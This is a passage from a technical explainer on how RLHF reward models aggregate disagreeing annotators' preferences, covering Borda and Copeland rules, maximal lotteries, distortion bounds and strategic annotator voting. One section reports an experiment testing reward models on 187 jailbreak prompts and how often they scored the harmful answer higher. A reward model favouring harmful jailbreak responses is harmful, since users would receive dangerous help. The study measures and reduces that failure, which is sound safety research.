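These results arise because an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across annotators. An annotator's percentile for an answer is the share of candidates they like less, with ties counted as half. An answer that someone considers vital can't rank higher than the top of their list, so the Borda count doesn't record how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this might be desirable, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

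Another voting rule would not recover the lost information. Suppose half of people value an answer at 3 and the other half at −1, relative to an alternative worth 0. The average value is 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the votes would still split evenly. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these two populations.

The possible loss of utility depends on how annotators choose. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for the case where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and annotators prefer the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility. A large $\eta$ means they nearly always pick the better answer, even when the difference is small. For large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio of the best available answer's average utility to the Borda winner's is at least about $\eta$ and at most proportional to $\eta^2$.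 The worst case gets worse as $\eta$ grows because annotators' choices reveal less about the size of $d$. If each annotator supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$. Maximal lotteries, a rule that can randomise between answers, achieves this bound.

These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. Collecting more information from each annotator can also help. Halpern and colleagues cite recent theoretical work showing that two comparisons from each annotator can identify the different types of voter in a population, given some assumptions about its structure. The time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

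### Which answers get compared

Borda scores an answer against the other candidates, so the score depends on how those candidates were chosen. In practice they usually come from a language model, which writes some kinds of answer more often than others. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, which covers this case, the developer draws both answers in each pair from the same distribution, and the fitted scores then follow each answer's probability of beating a random draw from that distribution.

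In the running example, B's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's against a draw of A or B, counting a draw of the same answer as a tie. Against C, A's win rate is 40 points higher. If C makes up a share $q$ of the draws, A's overall lead is therefore

$$0.4q - 0.1(1-q) = 0.5q - 0.1$$

A comes first only if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are C. The next table splits the remaining answers equally between A and B.

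| Share of C among sampled answers | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | 55.5% | B |
| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | Neither |
| 33% | 63.3% | 56.7% | A |
| 60% | 78.0% | 58.0% | A |

The annotators hold the same opinions in every row. A language model that tends to pad its answers will produce more of C, which raises the score of A.

Leaving out a pair can have a similar effect. Suppose the five annotators compare A with B and A with C, but the developer saves money by never asking about B and C. A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and B only 3 of its 5, yet the fitted model scores B 0.41 higher than A. B's mediocre result against C would have counted against it, but without that comparison the only evidence against B is its two losses to A. When some pairs are compared more often than others, neither raw wins nor win rates reliably predict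 the order of the fitted scores.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the simplest change, removing the third option. When their simulated population compared only red and blue, the trained model switched to blue, even though nobody's preference between the two had changed.

Near-duplicate answers cause a related problem, and language models can produce endless paraphrases. Suppose someone adds an answer D, which is C with even more padding, and every annotator ranks it immediately below C. The Borda totals become 12 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C and 2 for D, so A's lead over B grows from one point to three. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, so adding a near-copy has little effect on the other scores. But the developer has to define how similar two answers are, and the majority's favourite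 may still lose. If A and C each had 25% of the weight and B had 50%, A would come out slightly ahead.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each answer, to represent how much the value of the answer varies with hidden context. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

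$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A wide range indicates disagreement and need not shrink as more data arrives.

They first tried this in a simulation in which the candidates were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a candidate's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, utility was twice the number half the time and zero the other half, so the average was still the number. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and so it gave low scores to the candidates with the highest average utility. The distributional models correctly gave those candidates wide ranges of utility.

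Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their language-model experiment on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Initially the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied, so the context was not really hidden. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

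They then fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a reward model and tested it on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The middle column below gives the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The last column gives its accuracy, on a separate test set, in predicting which answer annotators found more helpful.

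| Reward model and training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
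| Ten values, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each answer by the pessimistic end of its range. Ranking by the mean gave worse results than the ordinary model, so outputting a distribution did not help by itself. With ten values, failures fell from 47 to 25 out of 187, which is probably a real difference. With the bell curve they fell only to 38, which could easily be chance. Nobody trained a chatbot on these scores, and the experiment created the hidden context deliberately, so we can't use it to estimate how much hidden context contributes to jailbreaks in deployed systems.

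The method was better at detecting disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in utility the answers themselves explained. For the bell-curve model, this share was 89% with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both.

How to treat a wide range is a separate decision, and ranking pessimistically, by a low percentile, doesn't suit every question. In the running example, bell curves can match all three vote shares almost exactly if A and C have narrow ranges and B has a very wide one. B then has the highest mean but ranks last by the 1st percentile, behind even C, which nobody puts first. Ranking this way would also count against mentioning the Pell Grant. It makes sense for safety, where a severe objection from a few people should carry weight, but on a question of taste it lets the least satisfied people decide.

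Later work still models more than one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model, the case in which the difference between two answers' scores follows a standard logistic distribution. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. For the five annotators, two models would be enough, one ranking the answers A, C, B with 40% of the weight and the other ranking them B, A, C with 60%. Together they would reproduce all three results, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do. The developer would still have to decide which of the two should guide the answer a given user sees.

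## Other ways to turn votes into rewards

Three of the five annotators who judged the cough answers ranked B first, but an ordinary reward model scores A higher. A developer who would rather follow the majority can do so by changing only the labels. Other methods change more of the pipeline, either by giving some annotators more influence or by not giving each answer a single score.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

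Before fitting, the developer replaces all the labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The fifteen comparisons in the running example become three: B over A, B over C and A over C. The fitted scores still rank answers by their wins, but a win now means beating another answer by majority vote. B has two wins, A has one and C has none. This way of ranking is called the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that fitting to majority labels always implements it, provided the reward model can give each answer any score.

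The method discards the size of each majority, so B's 3–2 win over A counts as much as A's 5–0 win over C. The three remaining labels are consistent with one another, so the fitted scores would move apart without limit unless the developer penalised large scores. If the developer subtracts 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, B finishes 1.76 above A; with a tenth of that penalty, the gap is 3.39. At $\beta = 5$, even the smaller gap multiplies the odds of B over A by more than 6,000 at the theoretical optimum, whereas the ordinary fit multiplied the odds of A over B by 4.6. Changing one of the five votes between A and B can therefore change which answer the model almost always gives.

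The method also needs many labels when preferences are closely split. If 60% of a population prefers B to A, the majority of five randomly chosen annotators will favour B only 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of the method is that it needs more annotators and data. The method also can't help when the majority's preference is itself the problem. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of comparisons went against mentioning the grant, and majority labels would turn that into 100%.

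### The axioms that ordinary fitting fails

The case for Copeland rests on axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have whatever the votes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that axioms are a better test than accuracy when annotators have different values, because there is then no common truth for the rule to estimate. Four of them matter here:

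- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Majority consistency:** an answer that more than half the annotators rank first comes first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** a Condorcet winner comes first.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.

Ordinary fitting fails the last three properties in the running example, because B is the first choice of three annotators and the ranking B > A > C agrees with every majority. It does satisfy Pareto optimality, because it scores A above C.

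That last guarantee doesn't extend to the linear reward models that Ge and colleagues study, which score each answer as a sum of fixed features weighted by $\theta$. The final layer of a language model works like this if the developer freezes the layers below it. A small example shows how such a model can contradict a preference that everyone shares.

Suppose the only features are accuracy and warmth. Everyone values accuracy a little, but 60% of annotators love warmth and 40% dislike it. They compare two pairs:

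- in the first, one answer has one more unit of warmth and one less of accuracy;
- in the second, one answer has two more units of both.

Warmth decides everybody's vote, so the warmer answer gets 60% both times. To predict 60%, the difference in scores has to be 0.405, which gives two equations:

$$\theta_{\text{warmth}} - \theta_{\text{accuracy}} = 0.405, \qquad 2\,\theta_{\text{warmth}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{accuracy}} = 0.405$$

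The solution is a weight of 0.30 on warmth and −0.10 on accuracy. When two answers are equally warm, the reward model therefore gives the less accurate one a higher score, although no annotator would prefer it.

Adding enough pairs that differ only in accuracy would fix this example. But Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even when annotators compare every pair equally often and the features can express each annotator's ranking. Their proof covers Bradley–Terry fitting and most other convex losses. According to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to polynomial reward models. They also showed that Pareto optimality holds again if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often, though pairwise majority consistency still fails.

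For linear models, majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the winner of each majority contest and must output a linear score. This doesn't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' more favourable result, which assumes unrestricted scores. Ge and colleagues' own rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the answers in Copeland order and takes the first one that a linear score could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms if a suitable linear ranking exists.

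Sometimes no linear score satisfies the axioms. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so a linear score can rank them only in that order or its reverse. If the annotators agree that the middle answer is best, the model needs an extra adjustment for that answer alone. Nasipuri and colleagues find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms and use it to measure how badly the features fit the votes. The adjustments are useless for answers nobody has judged, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer deploys only that part. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, this version broke the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear fit. That test favours the method, which was designed to minimise such violations, and it doesn't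 measure whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Counting everyone equally wastes information if some annotators are much more careful than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. In a simple version, the developer takes the majority choice on each item as a first guess and counts how often each annotator agrees with these guesses. The developer then weights the votes by estimated accuracy to get better guesses, uses those to improve the accuracy estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This is an example of expectation-maximisation.

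If annotators make mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, the best weight for the vote of an annotator who is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% annotator outvotes five 60% annotators.

The same procedure works badly on questions of taste. Among the five annotators in the running example, the three who put B first agree with the majority on all three pairs, and the other two agree on only one. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, to avoid infinite weights, gives estimated accuracies of 80% and 40%. Each annotator in the first group then gets a weight of 1.39, and each in the second gets −0.41, so a vote from the second group counts against the option it was cast for. After one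 round, the method gives a 99.3% probability that B is better than A, where the annotators split 3–2, but only 96.6% that A is better than C, where they all agreed.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, adapt expectation-maximisation to the choices that chatbot users make when an interface shows them two answers. Developers can't easily check these users with repeated items or test questions, so Cai and Li propose that two models of different quality write the answers. Someone who reads carefully should choose the better model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random. If attentive users choose it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

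$$\frac{1}{2} + \alpha\Big(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user picks the better model 74% of the time, and a user with $\alpha = 0.2$ picks it 55% of the time. The algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's attentiveness and drops those who seem careless. It uses the votes for each model but not the text.

The votes alone can't separate $\alpha$ from $\mu$. A 60% rate could come from an attentive user comparing two similar models, with $\mu = 0.6$, or from a careless user with $\alpha = 0.2$ comparing very different models, with $\mu = 1$. In their analysis, Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert judgements.

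They tested the filter on 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices, with an existing reward model standing in for an attentive reader. They then trained a language model by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat the same model before training. The last column is for a filter given each user's true attentiveness.

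| Models that wrote the answers | $\mu$ | No filter | Estimated filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter recovers more than half of the possible gain when the models differ and none of it when they don't. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. A real user who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's short answers would look careless, and the filter would remove that user.

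### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A cycle defeats any method that has to rank the answers. Suppose nine annotators rank three options, P, Q and R:

- two put P first, then Q, then R;
- four put Q first, then R, then P;
- three put R first, then P, then Q.

P beats Q by 5 to 4, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 7 to 2. Each option wins one majority contest, so all three tie under Copeland. Under Borda, Q and R tie on 10 points and P gets 7.

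A maximal lottery instead assigns each option a probability. Write $M_{xy}$ for the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. The probabilities $\pi$ form a maximal lottery if, for every option $y$,

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, M_{xy} \ge 0$$

This means that no fixed option beats the lottery on average. A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose an option and the winner collects the majority's margin. For the nine annotators, the lottery picks P with probability 3/9, Q with 5/9 and R with 1/9. Against P, for example, Q loses by 1 and R wins by 5, so the lottery's average margin is $-\frac{5}{9} + \frac{5}{9} = 0$. Q is five times as likely to be picked as R, although Borda ties them.

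Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to a language model. In place of a reward model, it uses a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can represent a cycle, or the three vote shares in the running example that no set of Bradley–Terry scores could match. Training looks for a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats:

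$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if annotators with no preference choose at random. They also trained Gemma 2 with a method of this kind on their simulated votes about colours. The model gave blue, the majority's favourite, almost every time, whether or not the third colour was an option. When the votes formed a symmetric cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained on an ordinary reward settled on one colour, green in that run.

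A maximal lottery mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the running example it gives B every time, so the two annotators who ranked B last never get their favourite, A. Xiao and colleagues propose instead that each group's favourite should appear in proportion to the group's size. For the five annotators, that means B 60% of the time and A 40%. They suggest approximating these proportions by the share of annotators who rank each answer first, which requires asking people for more than comparisons of isolated pairs. A sharing rule suits gift advice better than medical advice, where 40% of users would get an answer that most people consider worse.

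Nash learning produces a trained language model but no scores, so a developer who wants to filter or sort answers later needs another way to rank them.

### Distortion: the worst-case loss

Distortion measures how much people can lose when a rule picks the wrong answer. Axioms constrain the ranking but don't measure this loss. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the rule's choice. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 3 means people could end up with a third of what was possible.

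Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derived the bounds that Halpern and colleagues summarise, in which annotators pick the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$ when the utilities differ by $d$. The number of comparisons is unlimited, and each prompt stands alone. Define

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly $D(\eta)$. The distortion of Borda, and therefore of RLHF with no limit on how far training can go, is at most $D(\eta)^2$.

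| $\eta$ | Chance of picking the better answer when $d = 0.1$ | Maximal lotteries | Borda, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof that no rule can guarantee better than $D(\eta)$ from one comparison per annotator uses an example in which the votes don't reveal the most valuable answer. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but votes split evenly on every pair. The small group almost always votes for the special answer, while the large group votes against it only slightly more often than chance. A rule can therefore only guess, and with enough ordinary answers in the set it will almost certainly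 miss the special one. When annotators supply two or more comparisons each, an elaborate rule might detect the small group, but the bound still holds for any rule, such as Borda or maximal lotteries, that rarely picks an answer that loses every majority contest.

RLHF does much worse once training has to keep the language model close to its starting point. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$, whereas that of Nash learning stays at $D(\eta)$. A version of Gölz and colleagues' example uses three answers, again with $\eta = 10$:

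| Answer | Utility to 9,998 people in 10,000 | Utility to the other 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

The starting model almost never writes L, and the limit on training prevents it from learning to, so the choice is effectively between J and K. Both almost always lose to L, but K has a slightly better record because two people strongly favour it. If almost every comparison in the data involves L, the reward model scores K above J, and the trained model gives K, which is worth 500 times less than J. Nash learning compares J with K directly, and J wins 73% of the time.

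For this to happen, L has to be about 21,000 times as common in the comparisons as J or K, while being almost absent from what the model writes. Many near-copies of L would have the same effect, but the mismatch is extreme, and it can't arise if the developer draws the comparisons from the model being trained. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion of RLHF can be in that case, and their only lower bound is the one for Borda, about $\eta$. I therefore read the exponential result mainly as a reason to collect fresh comparisons from the current model.

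### What comparisons leave out

Such losses can also occur without disagreement between people. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that comparisons can fail to reveal the best option even when all annotators agree and nobody makes mistakes. In the paper's setup, the voters are questions and the candidates are strategies that a language model might use to answer them. The model can't always tell in advance which strategy a question needs, so to some extent it has to choose one for all of them. The table below gives numbers for a similar example.

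| Strategy | Value on question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total but isn't the best on any question. The direct strategy wins under Borda, with 4 points to the others' 3 and 2. It's also the Condorcet winner, so it also wins under Copeland and maximal lotteries. If the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 on each question, it would have the lowest total, but every comparison would have the same result.

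Zhao and colleagues prove that any method that learns from comparisons alone has cases where its loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The result assumes far more questions than strategies and holds even with unlimited, error-free data. Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds because their annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close, so the error rate reveals something about the size of the difference. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, since it is hard to verify how errors relate to strength of preference.

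They suspect that the problem affects reasoning, where checking and backtracking look like wasted effort if the question turns out to be easy. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, chose the one without in a substantial majority of cases. People might choose differently, especially if told to reward checking.

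The remedy is to ask for some numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor, with the number of ratings growing only as the squared logarithm of the number of options. But the ratings have to track real utility, and annotators with no settled view can't give ratings that do.

### How often the rules would disagree

These differences might rarely matter in practice. If a dataset has only two answers per prompt, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose the one the majority prefers. The rules can pick different winners only when there are at least three answers and opinion divides in particular ways.

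Xiao and colleagues offer another reason why RLHF works well despite failing the axioms. They argue that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, and that label is automatically the majority, so ordinary fitting already follows the Copeland rule and finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. They call this largely incidental, because developers collect single labels to save money.

But it finds the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the population's favourite. Suppose a different random annotator, from a population split like the five in the running example, labels each pair. The labels make B the winner 36% of the time and A the winner 40% of the time, and they form a cycle in the other 24%. The argument also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. Across thousands of similar prompts with one label per pair,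 the labels would again split 60–40, 60–40 and 100–0. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the prompts would be fitting the original votes and would prefer A.

None of these experiments shows that changing the rule makes a reward model better at predicting the choices of people outside its training data. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used simulated voters, as did Cai and Li, and Zhao and colleagues used an AI judge. Nasipuri and colleagues used real annotators' labels but counted axiom violations.

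Before paying for a new method, a developer can have about 25 people rank the same four answers to each of a few hundred prompts and count how often Borda and Copeland choose different winners. Extra labels for a majority vote add little on prompts where the two rules agree. If they differ, the developer can ask a fresh group to choose between the two winners, although that vote would itself favour the majority's answer. To judge average utility, the developer would need ratings of how much each answer helped.

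## How annotators can manipulate rankings and votes

The voting rules described so far count every ranking as the annotator's real preference. An annotator who knows the rule can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking they don't believe. If two of the five annotators who judged the cough answers act together, they can change which answer the reward model scores highest.

### Ranking a rival last

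Three of the five annotators prefer B, but A wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, partly because those three honestly rank A second. Each of them can take a point from A by ranking it last, below C (the padded version of A), a tactic voting theorists call burying.

| B supporters who bury A | A's points | B's points | C's points | B's fitted score minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 | −0.31 |
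| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.54 |

The last column comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the 15 comparisons in the rankings. At the theoretical optimum with $\beta = 5$, two insincere rankings multiply the odds of B over A by 3.9, while honest rankings multiply the odds of A over B by 4.6.

Only two of the 15 comparisons are then untrue, and both rank C above A. The tactic therefore also works when annotators see one pair at a time, and a developer who rechecked only the comparisons involving B would find nothing wrong.

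Burying can also backfire. If all three supporters of B bury A, the other two annotators can respond by ranking C first, because they prefer C to B. C then wins with 7 points, against 6 for B and 2 for A, although all five annotators prefer A to C.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Take a rule that always picks an option if more than half the annotators rank it first, and suppose three annotators' rankings form a cycle: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. No option has a majority of first places. If the rule picks A, the second annotator, who ranks A last, can claim to like C best. C then has two of the three first places and wins, and the second annotator prefers C to A. In the same way, the third annotator can make A win if the rule picks B, and the first can make B win if it picks C, so someone gains by lying whichever option the rule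 picks.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that rules without this majority property have the same weakness. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Any strategyproof voting rule that can choose at least three different winners must give one voter all the power. Majority voting avoids this problem when there are only two answers, but not when there are three.

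The theorem covers rules that name one winner without using chance. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either adopt a particular voter's favourite or only ever choose between two fixed options. Picking an annotator at random and using their favourite answer is a mixture of this kind, and it is strategyproof. Maximal lotteries aren't such a mixture, so an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under them too.

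Developers can prevent this manipulation if annotators' preferences have a known structure. Suppose five annotators disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Their ideals are 50, 80, 120, 200 and 400 words. If the developer uses the average, 170 words, the annotator who wants 200 can get exactly that by asking for 350. If the developer uses the median, 120 words, asking for 350 changes nothing, and asking for less than 120 could only move the result further from 200. Preferences about whole answers rarely fit on a single scale like this, but a method described below applies the median to one feature at a time.

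### How much effort each rule demands

The theorem guarantees that opportunities for manipulation exist, but they may be rare. In the running example, no annotator can manipulate the Copeland rule to their advantage. B wins both of its majority contests. Its three supporters already have the result they want, and the other two annotators already rank B last, so they can't lower it further.

A slightly different set of rankings shows how Copeland can be manipulated:

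- two annotators rank F > G > H;
- two rank G > F > H;
- one ranks H > G > F.

G beats F by 3 to 2 and H by 4 to 1, so it wins under Copeland. It also wins under Borda, with 7 points to F's 6. If both supporters of F bury G by falsely ranking it last, F wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5. Under Copeland, the same two false rankings make H beat G by 3 to 2, which creates a cycle in which every option has one win. If the developer then fits a reward model to the majority labels, all three answers get the same score, and the language model keeps its original probabilities for them. This gives F's supporters some chance of getting F, whereas G would have won if they had ranked honestly.

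The difference is clearer with 1,000 annotators in the same proportions. Under Borda, G leads by 200 points, so 201 of F's 400 supporters have to bury it. Under Copeland, 301 of them have to bury G to overturn its 800–200 majority over H, and this produces only the three-way tie. The first 299 insincere rankings have no effect under Copeland, but with ordinary reward-model fitting each one narrows the gap between the scores and so makes the trained model slightly more likely to write F. Copeland is harder to manipulate here, but it can be very sensitive when a contest is almost tied.

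To manipulate the result, a supporter of B also has to know that A is the main rival and that C isn't about to win. Annotators who see a single pair and never learn how colleagues voted can't easily work this out for one prompt. Working it out is much easier for someone who wants to promote or suppress a style that recurs throughout the dataset.

### Adding near-copies

Somebody can manipulate a Borda count without any dishonest votes by changing the list of candidates. Suppose they add a slightly worse copy of B, which every annotator ranks immediately below the original. B gains one point from each of the five annotators, while A gains one only from the two who prefer it to B. The new totals are 11 for B, 9 for A, 6 for the copy and 4 for C, so B now wins.

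A supporter of A could respond by adding a worse copy of A, which would tie A and B at 14 points each. A second copy would put A ahead again, so the winner depends on who can add more copies. Under Copeland or a maximal lottery, B would win throughout, because it beats A, C and all the copies in majority contests.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe the same trick in comparisons of whole models. Perlitz and colleagues (2024) showed that when models are ranked by average win rate, a variant of Borda, a developer can raise a model's position by submitting many slightly weaker models.

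The effect of Procaccia and colleagues' correction for near-copies depends on how annotators judge the copies. If B and its copy share the weight that B had alone, and annotators are indifferent between the two, B's average win rate stays at its original 56.7% and A wins with 63.3%. But if all five annotators notice that the copy is slightly worse, B's rate rises to 65.0% and B still overtakes A.

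### When one annotator shapes the trained model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study annotators who care about what the final language model does. Each annotator judges a fixed set of pairs and values answers by a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and warmth. An annotator can lie by choosing as someone with different weights would. The final model is meant to maximise average utility across annotators.

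They first prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. One method estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature, then maximises total utility. Suppose one annotator values only accuracy and another only warmth. The first answer has half a unit of each feature, and the second has three-quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. If both annotators judge honestly, the first answer has a total utility of 1 and the second 0.75, so the first wins. If the annotator who values accuracy pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75. The second answer then wins, and that annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The other method, which maximises the utility of the least satisfied annotator, fails in a similar example.

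In the worst case, one annotator who lies can make the first method choose a policy worth almost nothing when a nearly ideal one was available. In the proof's example, only the liar's preferred answer has a feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points, and the liar claims the strongest possible preference for that feature. This works because everyone else's preferences are weak and add up to no more than one person is allowed to claim. Annotators supply only choices, so the method has to infer the strength of a preference from its consistency, and someone who picks the bulleted answer every time appears to care a great deal about bullet points.

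Guaranteeing strategyproofness can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. With forty annotators, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, this limit is 2.5%. A bad case arises when each annotator has a different favourite answer that is worthless to everyone else, and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Picking a random annotator's favourite then pleases only one person in forty and never selects the shared second choice.

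### Limiting the gain from a lie

A developer can settle for making lies unprofitable in most cases, or for limiting how much anyone gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median method that works in three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across annotators.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

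They prove that, with high probability, an annotator's gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the annotator's comparisons reveal little about some policies the method might choose. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person roughly halves the bound. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many comparisons are enough.

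The guarantee also assumes that the language model can adjust every feature independently, for example by making its answers more accurate without making them longer. The model then moves each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median weight, so an annotator who wants more warmth cannot gain by misreporting that preference. When changing one feature also changes others, an annotator can sometimes get more of one feature by giving up another, and this argument fails.

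A second theorem says that the method approaches the best average utility as the number of annotators grows, provided that the number of comparisons per annotator grows faster than the square of the number of annotators. The proof assumes that the median preference converges on the average one, which is true when preferences are spread symmetrically but not when they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has an average value of 1.2 but a median of −1, so the median method would never favour mentioning it, however many annotators were added.

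Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, limit the power of groups instead of individuals' incentives. For them, a group is everyone who shares the same favourite answer. If the group makes up a share $w$ of annotators, then even when its members lie, the trained model must give their favourite with probability no greater than

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1,\quad \gamma_1 > 0$$

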